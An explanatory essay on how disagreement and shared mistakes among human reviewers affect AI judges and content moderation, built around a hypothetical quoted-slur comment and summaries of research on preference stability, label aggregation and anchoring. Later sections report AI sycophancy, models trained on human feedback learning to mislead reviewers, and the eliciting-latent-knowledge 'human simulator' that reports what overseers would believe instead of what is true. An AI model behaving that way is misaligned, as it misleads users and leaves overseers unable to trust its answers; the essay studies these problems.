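Suppose the platform sends each appeal that quotes a slur to two reviewers. One appeal concerns the version in which the woman posts only the man's words, in reply to a friend who asked about her journey. The first reviewer votes to keep the comment and the second votes to remove it. A week later, the first reviewer sees the same appeal again and votes to remove the comment. An engineer who wants the system to match human judgement now has three votes to choose from.

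### The same question ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their minds like this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide people.

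The first study began with 30people and the second with 82. The second used more complicated patients and showed each repeated pair twice per session. Many people dropped out, so the results come from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers. A person's stability on a pair is the percentage of times she chose the patient she picked more often, so it can't be lower than 50%. The table gives the results of the second study.

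| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 7.5 s |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 7.5 s |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 7.8 s |
| Disputed 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 9.8 s |
| Disputed 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.6 s |
| Disputed 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 8.8 s |

In the first study, only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial divided people, and its average stability was 89.7%. So on the four disputed pairs, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%. In the second study, only 5 of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

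Two answers from the same person differ more often than these figures suggest. If she gives her usual answer with probability s, two of her answers differ with probability 2s(1 − s). Stability on the first disputed pair had a mean of 0.858 and a standard deviation of 0.141, so the average over all participants is

2 × (0.858 − 0.858² − 0.141²) = 0.20

A developer who asked everyone about this pair twice would get two different answers from about one person in five.

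Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered the same pair differently. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the second disputed pair. The inconsistency wasn't simply due to how much people had to compare either, because the patients differed on all five features in the first easy pair as well as in the disputed pairs.

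The best explanation in the data is that people change their answers when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight she put on each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were. On the disputed pairs, answers were more stable when the gap was wider (a correlation of 0.43). This complicates the active methods that choose moral questions near a person's decision boundary, because she is least likely to answer those the same way twice.

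*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a larger study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time. They again changed their answers more often on harder pairs, and people who took longer to answer gave somewhat less stable answers.

Some of these people came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, a developer should trust their earlier answers, but if they were working out what mattered to them, the later ones are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons. The platform has the same problem with the reviewer who reversed her vote. She may have been tired the second time, or she may have thought of something she had missed the first time,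 and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

### How closely a system can agree

In the first disputed pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and has two elderly dependants. Patient B would gain 20 years and has one, but has waited longer and could work more hours after the transplant. People chose A 63.2% of the time. Suppose a system chooses A with probability q, and an answer drawn at random from the pool is A with probability p. They match with probability

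qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With p = 0.632, this is largest when q = 1. A system that always chooses A matches 63.2% of answers, and no system can do better without knowing who is answering. If the system instead chooses A as often as people do, q equals p and the result is

0.632² + 0.368² = 0.399 + 0.135 = 0.535

This is also how often two independently drawn human answers match. A system that perfectly reproduced the split among people would therefore score almost 10 points lower than one that always gave the majority answer. Developers who choose systems by their agreement with individual labels will tend to choose the second kind.

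Knowing who is answering raises the limit.

| Prediction | Compared with | Match |
|---|---|---|
| An answer drawn from the pool | Another answer from the pool | 53.5% |
| Always A | An answer from the pool | 63.2% |
| One answer from a person | Another answer from the same person | about 80% |
| A person's usual answer | Any of her answers | 85.8% |

The last figure is a little too high because the researchers worked out each person's usual answer from the same answers they then compared it with. Someone who answered all 20 showings by tossing a coin would appear to be about 59% stable.

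Suppose an engineer reports that a new model agrees with individual reviewers 90% of the time on comments as divisive as this pair. The model can't have learned to do that from the comments. The reviewers may have seen the model's answer before giving their own, the team may have dropped the comments on which reviewers disagreed, or the test may have used labels that were already in the training data. Agreement of 55% would be less suspicious, since another reviewer would agree no more often.

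When an AI judge agrees poorly with people, the judge may not be at fault. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether a chatbot had held its position or given in when a user attacked it. On 30 items, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judge agreed with people at 0.405 to 0.469. The sample is small, but the results give no sign that a second person would have done better than the judge.

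A group's verdict is usually easier to match than one member's, because averaging cancels some of the differences between people. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared three people and three AI judges who rated the stance of 200 texts. The average correlation was 0.77 between pairs of people and 0.79 between pairs of AI judges, but the people's median ratings and the judges' median ratings had a correlation of 0.85. A developer who reports only the 0.85 is describing agreement with a panel, and a user who deals with a single reviewer will not experience that level of agreement.

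### Four targets and three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers see the woman's comment with the whole thread. Two vote to keep it, and the third, who belongs to the group the slur targets, votes to remove it. The platform can turn their votes into training data in four ways.

| Target | What the system learns | What this keeps | What this loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Keep | A clear decision | The dissent |
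| Full distribution of labels | 67% keep, 33% remove | The fact that people disagree | Who disagrees, and why |
| A model for each person or group | Two reviewers would keep it, one would remove it | Whose view is whose | A single decision; each model also gets only one label on this type |
| Verdict after discussion | Keep, because she was answering her friend | The reason | The first opinions, and whether the dissenter changed her mind or gave in |

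The majority label is the least reliable with so few people. If reviewers as a whole would split 63.2% to 36.8%, the chance that a panel of three sides with the minority is

3 × 0.368² × 0.632 + 0.368³ = 0.31

There is also a 30% chance that all three agree, in which case the platform would not know that the comment was disputed. The same thing happens in real data. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) cite ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the subsets chosen for relabelling, the original majority label differed from the majority of the 100 for 25% of the examples from one source and 32% of those from another.

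To train on the full distribution, a developer replaces the single label with the shares of people who gave each answer. If q is the share who voted to keep the comment and p is the model's predicted probability, the loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. This works well with 100 labels. With three, the share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and if the true split is 63 to 37, the panel will return 67% less than half the time. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) deals with uncertain shares by deliberately disturbing them during training, so that the judge depends less on their exact values. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu and colleagues pull the shares for each case towards the average for all training cases. Both precautions are reasonable, but the second makes a rare comment look more like an ordinary one, as softening the labels did in reward models.

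Even with a predicted distribution, the platform still has to decide whether to keep or remove each comment. It could send comments with a predicted split to a person, which is probably the best use of a distribution in moderation.

Separate models for each person or group keep track of who dissented, but each model has to learn almost everything from that person's or group's votes on ordinary comments. A panel of reviewers may also include nobody from the group most affected. If one reviewer in ten belongs to that group, a randomly chosen panel of three has a 73% chance of having no members from it.

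Discussion can reveal that one reviewer had missed the friend's question, and it produces a reason that the platform can store with the precedent. But it takes three people's time at once, and a confident reviewer may wear down the others. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports a procedure that takes less of people's time. When the three annotators disagreed strongly about a conversation, they passed it to a fourth, senior annotator. This settles the case, but the verdict is one experienced person's opinion and may not be what the group would have agreed on.

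For rare cases, the platform should store each vote along with the reviewer's reason and any group membership she chooses to share. It can calculate a majority or a distribution from those records later, but it can't recover the votes from a majority label. It should also collect the votes before reviewers discuss the case.

### Whether AI judges can predict the split

The platform can't ask 100 people about every rare comment, so it would help if an AI judge could predict how their ratings would split. Lyu and colleagues tested four judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters on human ratings from 14 benchmarks, which included summaries, chat replies and moral verdicts on anecdotes. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between each judge's probabilities for the ratings and the shares of people who gave them. The distance is 0 when the two are identical and 0.83 when they don't overlap.

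The main judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average distance of 0.565. For comparison, a judge certain that everyone would choose patient A in the first disputed pair would have a distance of 0.39.

Part of this error has little to do with disagreement, because the distance is also large when a judge uses the rating scale differently from people. Adjusting the judge's output probabilities to fit human ratings reduced the average distance to 0.377. The researchers' own method, which changes the activity inside one layer of the model, reduced it to 0.352. A simple correction fixed much of the problem, but the corrected judges' distributions still differed substantially from the human ones. These were small, older models, and larger ones may do better.

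Other work from 2026 is consistent with this. On judgements of emotion, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) is slightly more encouraging. It cites a study by Kulmizev and colleagues in which disagreement among AI labels partly resembled disagreement among people, though the pattern varied from model to model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that agreement scores, the usual test, provide little information about whether judges and people find the same cases hard. A judge can have a good overall score and still be confident about the comments that divide reviewers, in which case it won't defer them.

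A judge may also treat one acceptable answer as the only one. *PolyAlign* (2026), which trains models to reproduce the variety of human replies, suggests that general-purpose judges may favour a familiar assistant style over replies that are equally valid for the people concerned. One of its training methods was rated close to the best by a judge built on Llama but much lower by one built on Qwen, so the ranking of the methods depended partly on the choice of judge.

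### Judges fitted to one expert

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI judge does better when it imitates one expert or a mixture of experts. They collected about 3,000 scores for some 300 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts had at least five years of experience in their fields and used the same written rubric, but their agreement was often close to chance. On technical validity in materials chemistry, it was worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.28).

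The researchers then gave AI judges up to nine examples of past scores. A personalised judge got scores from the expert it had to predict, while an aggregate judge got scores from other experts. The table shows two comparisons. The first, for judges built on Qwen3 models, is the share of an expert's top half of ideas that the judge also put in its top half. Guessing would give about 0.5. The second is the alpha between GPT-5 mini and the expert.

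| Criterion | Top half, aggregate | Top half, personalised | Alpha, aggregate | Alpha, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.594 | 0.638 | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | 0.455 | 0.621 | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 0.681 | 0.560 | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.660 | 0.638 | −0.028 | −0.119 |
| User need | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.486 | 0.667 | 0.048 | 0.257 |

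Personalised judges did better than the aggregate judge on four of the six criteria by both measures. One expert rated an idea for customising medical records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness because he saw it as a known use. His personalised judge also gave it 2, while the aggregate judge gave it 4, a score that may not reflect any single expert's standard.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that experts are consistent with themselves even when they disagree with each other. This fits most of the results. Innovativeness was among the criteria the experts agreed on most, so it makes sense that examples from other experts worked just as well there as an expert's own. But the experts hardly agreed on competitive advantage, and personalised judges did no better on that. Perhaps the experts weren't consistent with themselves on that criterion. Having them score the same ideas again a week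 later, as Boerstler and colleagues did with kidneys, would test this.

A personal model can't be more consistent than the person it imitates. In the larger kidney study, one type of model was trained on a single participant's answers, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. For the least stable group, its errors also tended to increase with time since training. Personal models outperformed a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but GPT-2 is a different kind of model, so that comparison can't show how much personalisation helped.

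### When the human baseline moves

The corrections for AI judges in the previous section assume that human scores are consistent. Singh and colleagues found that their consistency depends on what people are scoring. Three trained annotators and two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, evaluated 242 customer service conversations with voice agents. To measure how much the annotators disagreed on each measure, the researchers divided the range of their average scores by the mean of those averages. The result was 0.11 for whether the agent got key details right, 0.46 for how many turns it took to recover from a speech recognition error, and 0.77 for whether the agent still achieved the customer's goal after such an error.

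In one set of telecom conversations, the three annotators counted averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns to recover. The ratio that Singh and colleagues report for the first annotator implies that GPT-4.1 counted about 0.2. A developer would have to multiply GPT-4.1's count by 6 to match the first annotator, 22 to match the second, or 9 to match the third. Choosing one of these multipliers would not make the correction right, because the annotators first need a clearer definition of when a recovery begins and ends.

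On safety, by contrast, the annotators largely agreed with each other but not with the judges, so the judges need fixing. All three annotators scored the telecom conversations between 0.79 and 1.00 on whether the agent handled irreversible actions safely, while the judges' implied scores were only about 0.15 to 0.25. The researchers think the judges sometimes treated a transfer to a human as a failure when it was the safe thing to do.

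The researchers compared averages over whole sets of conversations, which can match even when annotators disagree about individual conversations. Also, one annotator's retail scores were identical in all three versions of the test, so those scores can't serve as an independent check.

### Error or information

Researchers disagree about what this variation means. Some treat it as error around a true label. Their classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each reviewer's error rates together, and gives more weight to reviewers who appear more reliable. Others try to reproduce the distribution of answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explicitly distinguishes these approaches and adopts the second.

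The case for treating disagreement as error is strongest when there is a fact that reviewers can get wrong. If one reviewer says the woman was insulting her friend and another says she was answering a question, reading the thread settles who is right, and a model that learned to be 50% sure would be worse. Fairness is another reason to treat disagreement as error, even when there is no true answer. Whether a user's comment stays up shouldn't depend on which reviewer was on shift. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that a person who is indifferent between two kidney patients is deciding for people who care which one is chosen.

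The kidney data give this side some further support. Two answers drawn from the pool for the first disputed pair differ 46.5% of the time, while two answers from the same person differ about 20% of the time. So roughly 44% of the variation comes from people disagreeing with themselves, which differences in values between people can't explain.

The other side's argument starts from the remaining 56%, which does depend on the person. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues that combining labels on subjective tasks such as hate speech can build in the majority's bias, partly because some groups are offended by phrases that others accept. Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse. If the few reviewers whom a slur targets consistently vote to remove it and most of their colleagues disagree, the method will tend to treat the targeted reviewers as unreliable and give their votes less weight on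 the comments they know most about.

Using a distribution of answers requires deciding whose answers it should contain. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that an AI judge should learn the full range of preferences in a target population. The platform would have to decide whether that population is its reviewers, all its users, or the users the slur targets.

It makes sense to treat disagreement as error when the question is factual or a rule's wording settles the case, and as information when the question is about offence, taste or priority. If the output affects only the person who asked for it, such as the tone of a chatbot's reply, a personal model can give each user what she prefers. Content moderation is harder, because people's values differ but one decision applies to everyone who reads the thread. The platform can use the distribution of judgements to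 identify comments that need discussion, then apply the resulting decision to everyone.

The platform can often find out which kind of disagreement it has over a particular rare comment by showing the three reviewers the full thread and asking them again a week later. If they now agree, they had probably been missing a fact. If each repeats her first answer, they probably hold different views about what the platform should tolerate. If they switch sides, the comment is a close call, and the platform should pick an answer and apply it consistently. This takes three extra judgements per comment, which is reasonable for a case that will serve as a precedent. It can't expose a mistake that all three reviewers share.

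## When reviewers share the same mistake

Suppose the three reviewers see only the woman's reply, a slur and a few insulting words, without the rest of the thread. All three vote to remove it. She was repeating the man's words to her friend, so all three made the same mistake. The platform will get the same verdict if it asks them again a week later or shows thirty more reviewers the same screen.

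Random error averages out as labels accumulate, and honest disagreement is visible in the votes. A systematic error doesn't average out, and it isn't visible in the votes either, since the votes on this reply look just like the votes on a plain death threat.

### Two worlds with the same labels

The platform wants a policy for replies of this kind, and it considers two possibilities. In the reporting world, 80% of such replies repeat what somebody else said. In the attacking world, 80% of them insult the person they answer. Reviewers see only the reply, so they vote the same way in both worlds, say 90% of the time for removal. Bayes' rule gives the effect of their votes on the platform's odds:

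odds after the votes = odds before × P(votes in the reporting world) / P(votes in the attacking world)

The two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1. If the platform starts at even odds, it will still be at even odds after a million votes.

Now suppose reviewers can read the thread and judge 90% of replies correctly. They vote to keep the reply 74% of the time in the reporting world and 26% of the time in the attacking world. Each vote to keep therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the reporting world by 2.85, and each vote to remove divides them by 2.85. Seven votes to keep and three to remove bring the odds to 66 to 1, so these ten informed votes are stronger evidence of which world we are in than a million uninformed ones.

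In practice, some reviewers might guess the context from a username, so that 88% vote for removal in the reporting world and 90% in the attacking world. About 15,000 votes would then be enough to tell the worlds apart, but only if the platform already knew both percentages. To learn them, it would have to read many threads, which would answer the original question anyway.

Missing context can lead reviewers to make the same mistake, and so can their instructions. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If the rubric covers only factual accuracy, every careful reviewer will pass the answer, and their agreement will make it look like a good one.

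### A claimed exponential barrier

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, tries to calculate how many labels such a problem requires. In the paper, α is the share of all cases on which feedback is biased, and ε is the strength of the bias, measured as the distance between 50% and the share of labels that favour one of two answers. If 1 in 1,000 comments is of the biased type and labels on those comments split 60 to 40, α is 0.001 and ε is 0.1. According to the abstract, any learning algorithm faced with such bias needs exponentially many samples to tell two possible worlds apart, unless it can identify the cases where feedback is unreliable.

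The proof does not support this claim, because it assumes different reviewers from those in the abstract. Feedback can be systematically wrong in two ways:

- Reviewers favour the same answer in both worlds. The labels are then identical, and no number of samples can separate the worlds.
- Reviewers favour the worse answer in each world. The labels then differ, but the majority points to the wrong world.

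The proof identifies the world by taking the majority of the labels, which works only if reviewers choose the better answer more often than not in each world. The hurried reviewers, who were right 60% of the time, meet this condition.

For these reviewers, the paper derives a lower and an upper bound. Let n be the number of cases sampled, γ the cost of acting on the wrong world, and η the expected cost that the developer is willing to accept. The lower bound is

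expected cost ≥ (γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ), with κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

where κ is close to 8ε² when ε is small. The upper bound applies when the developer can recognise the biased type. It is then enough to sample

n = ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

Setting the lower bound equal to η and solving for n gives about ln(γ/4η) / (8αε²). Both bounds therefore give n on the order of 1/(αε²). With the values above and η set to a twentieth of γ, the lower bound gives about 20,000 samples and the upper bound about 150,000. The second figure equals the number of random labels the platform needed with its hurried reviewers, because the calculation is the same.

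The exponential in the lower bound limits how fast the expected cost can fall as samples accumulate. The abstract instead gives exp(nαε²) as the number of samples needed, which can't be right because n is itself the number of samples.

Recognising the type reduces the number of labels the platform needs. If the platform instead counted all votes together, and votes on all other comments split evenly, the rare type would shift the total by only αε, and the platform would need about 150 million labels. That is a thousand times as many, but the number is still of the order of 1/(αε)², not exponential.

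Knowing where reviewers are unreliable does not reveal the right answer, though. Gaikwad suggests flagging cases on which two models trained on different data disagree, but both models would learn a mistake that all reviewers share. Another suggestion is to look for cases where a model's predictions don't match an audit's labels. This finds shared mistakes only if the auditors know something the reviewers don't.

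### Reporting what is so, or predicting the reviewer

The platform's model may have more information than the reviewers. If its input includes the whole thread, it could detect that the woman was answering a friend. Whether it uses that information depends on its training.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault's locks and other devices, using a model that predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and choose the ones that look good. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video would still look fine. The prediction model must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses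 the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

Researchers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter would give answers that match those labels. One, the "direct translator", translates the information in the prediction model into terms that people use. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

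| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief walks out with it in plain view | An empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake | A diamond | Gone | Still there | Still there |

The reporters give the same answers in the first two rows, so they have the same loss, and a million more carefully labelled examples like these would not favour either of them. If a shared mistake like the one in the third row gets into the training data, it favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. A direct translator that gives the person's label a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that case, while a human simulator that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01.

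On the platform, a direct translator would report that the woman was quoting someone. A human simulator would read the same thread but, because reviewers can't see it, predict that they would vote to remove the comment. Both would match the reviewers' votes on nearly all other comments.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translating is a more natural solution than simulating people, since the prediction model has already inferred what is happening. But the labels come from people, so imitating people is in a sense the correct way to produce them. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy would fail, so their argument shows that this strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it fails in practice.

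Adding a term to the training objective that favours honest reporters is hard. A simulator's answers depend only on what a person would see, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the prediction model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without being any more truthful.

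### Answers that please reviewers

Evidence from language models suggests that training can favour what reviewers believe over what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were sycophantic, meaning they tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers also looked for the source in human feedback, and found that people in Anthropic's comparison data were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views.

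The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user confidently stated one of them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human reviewers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, because a misconception is hard for reviewers when they are inclined to believe it themselves.

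Reviewers can also become less accurate as a model learns what convinces them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18.3 points on programming tasks.

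When training makes reviewers more likely to approve a model's wrong answers, their approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and reviewers approve 90% of those. If they also approve 40% of the wrong answers, 31% of all approved answers are wrong. If training raises the 40% to 64%, that share rises to 42%, even though the reviewers are following the same instructions.

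Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *SycEval* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models showed sycophancy in 58% of cases when users disputed their answers to mathematical and medical questions. That figure overstates the harm, because the model moved to a correct answer in about 44% of cases and to a wrong one in only about 15%. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked models to prove false but plausible-looking statements, and the best model went along with 29% of them. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than its predecessor, so developers can reduce the problem when they measure it. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training amplifies the comparisons' bias towards agreement, and derive a penalty for agreement that the facts don't justify, but to apply it a developer needs a way to know when agreement is unjustified.

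OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users reported that the model praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions, such as stopping psychiatric medication. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

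Users who enjoy agreement will tend to rate it highly, so collecting more ratings would have reduced random error but not removed the bias. OpenAI also reported that a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but that trial relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the model even though some internal testers had said its behaviour seemed slightly off. It had made several changes at once and said they may have combined to cause the problem, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

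### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

A platform can cause a shared mistake by showing all its reviewers the same suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, people read excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as distrust of vaccines. Some people saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

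| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy, scored against the majority (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its measured accuracy rose only because people had adopted its answers. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

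One of the rarest labels was for excerpts in which someone said they based their decision on data. Without suggestions, the majority applied it to only four excerpts. When other people saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the number rose to 19. A model that applies a rare category too freely can therefore make it look common, with human labels that seem to confirm it.

The task was subjective, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. It does show that the labels were no longer an independent check. A second model would not necessarily provide one either, because two models can both interpret a label in a way that people don't. Llama's labels agreed more with GPT-4's (0.62) than with those of unassisted people (0.44).

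*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used cases with a known answer. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system gave assessments that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the assessment, and half judged it afterwards. On the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

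A second experiment with 260 people used clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average guilt rating of 18.1, and people who judged after seeing it gave 28.2. The effect was smaller, but it occurred in cases that people could easily have decided alone.

An AI's suggestions can also keep influencing people after it stops helping them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had people decide from the colour of cells whether a tissue sample showed signs of an invented disease. The rule was simple, but the AI that assisted them was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. After 60 samples with the AI, participants classified another 25 without it. The table gives their error rates on that kind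 of sample in the third experiment.

| Group | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI help, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI help, with a warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped receiving its advice. The warning had little effect while the AI was advising them, but it reduced the errors they carried over. Participants were not doctors, and professionals with more at stake might resist bad advice better. Still, the platform's reviewers could similarly get into the habit of removing quoted slurs if they spend months confirming a model's decisions to remove them.

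### Remedies and what they aim at

Some remedies for shared mistakes recover what reviewers think already. Others give the system a different judgement to reproduce.

| Remedy | Applied to the woman's reply | What the system learns to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first judgement | Reviewers vote before they see the model's verdict | The same reviewers' own view |
| More time and information | Reviewers read the thread | The same reviewers' informed view |
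| Expert panel | People who know how the slur is used decide | The experts' view |
| AI critique | A model points out the friend's question | Reviewers' view of what the model chose to show them |
| Later outcome | The platform checks how the friend responded | A fact about what happened |
| Training on easier cases | The model learns from replies whose meaning is plain | What people would say if they could see what the model sees |

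Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's suggestion removes the suggestion's influence without changing the target, but only if the platform keeps that first answer. When Agudo's participants judged first and then saw the AI's wrong assessment, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. That was not significantly better than the 34.2% accuracy of people who confirmed or changed the AI's assessment without first making their own judgement. The platform should therefore use the first answer as the label, and ask for a reason if a reviewer later wants to change it.

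People who judge blind also miss the AI's help when it is right. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of people who saw its assessment before judging got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. If a model is right about ordinary comments and wrong about rare ones, it makes sense to show its verdicts in routine work and hide them from people labelling data for training or testing. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that some of those people should never have worked with the model.

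The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that when reviewers see an AI judge's score first, their corrections carry its bias back into the judge. It overstates the evidence in saying that Agudo's participants usually agreed blindly. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment outright, though many others moved part of the way towards it. The post adds that grading complex answers without help is slow and tiring, and proposes that experts decide what information a good answer must contain and a model then search the answers for it. On the platform, reviewers could first list what they need to know about a quoted slur, such as who said it and to whom, and the model could find those facts in the thread.

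### More information, and different people

People in Evans's experiments gave better answers when they had more time, but extra time helps with a shared mistake only if reviewers can use it to find something out. A reviewer who spent ten minutes looking at the woman's reply without the thread would still find both worlds equally likely. Wen's reviewers had up to ten minutes and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained than before.

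Reviewers who can see the thread can correct themselves, and the result is still recognisably their judgement. In their vault example, Christiano and colleagues also support adding sensors and paying closer attention, but they doubt this will be enough once a system can find plans that fool every sensor.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems when they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the average of n reviewers is as precise as that of

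n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, three reviewers are worth 1.9 independent ones and a hundred are worth only 3.3. Three people whose errors are unrelated would do almost as well as the hundred. Even this formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If all hundred reviewers misread a phrase in the same way every time, averaging removes none of the error.

A panel should therefore include people who know different things. Tallam gives the example of an official who can tell whether a chatbot has quoted a rule correctly and a citizen who can tell whether its instructions are possible to follow. For the slur, the platform might want a moderator who knows the rule and someone from the group it targets.

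Expert reviewers can inform the judgement a system is meant to match, but they can also replace it with their own. If they know that a phrase is a coded threat, other reviewers would probably agree with their verdict once someone explained the phrase. If they tolerate less offence than the public does, a system trained on their labels matches the experts' values instead of the public's. Experts may also share mistakes that come from their own training.

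### Critiques and arguments from AI

A model trained on a wide range of text can point out mistakes that reviewers missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to write critiques of computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also described bugs that didn't exist, but contractors working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught a similar number of real bugs.

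The experiments on anchoring also apply to critiques, because a critique is a suggestion. One safeguard is to have a second model argue the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge couldn't read. The models could quote passages, and software marked the quotations that appeared in the text. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

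These judges, like reviewers who can't see the thread, lacked information that both debaters had. The quotations were probably important because the judge could rely on them without trusting either debater. On the platform, one model could quote the friend's question and the other could quote anything that suggests an attack. Debate offers less protection when the deciding fact is not in any text the judge can check, or when both models have learned the same false belief.

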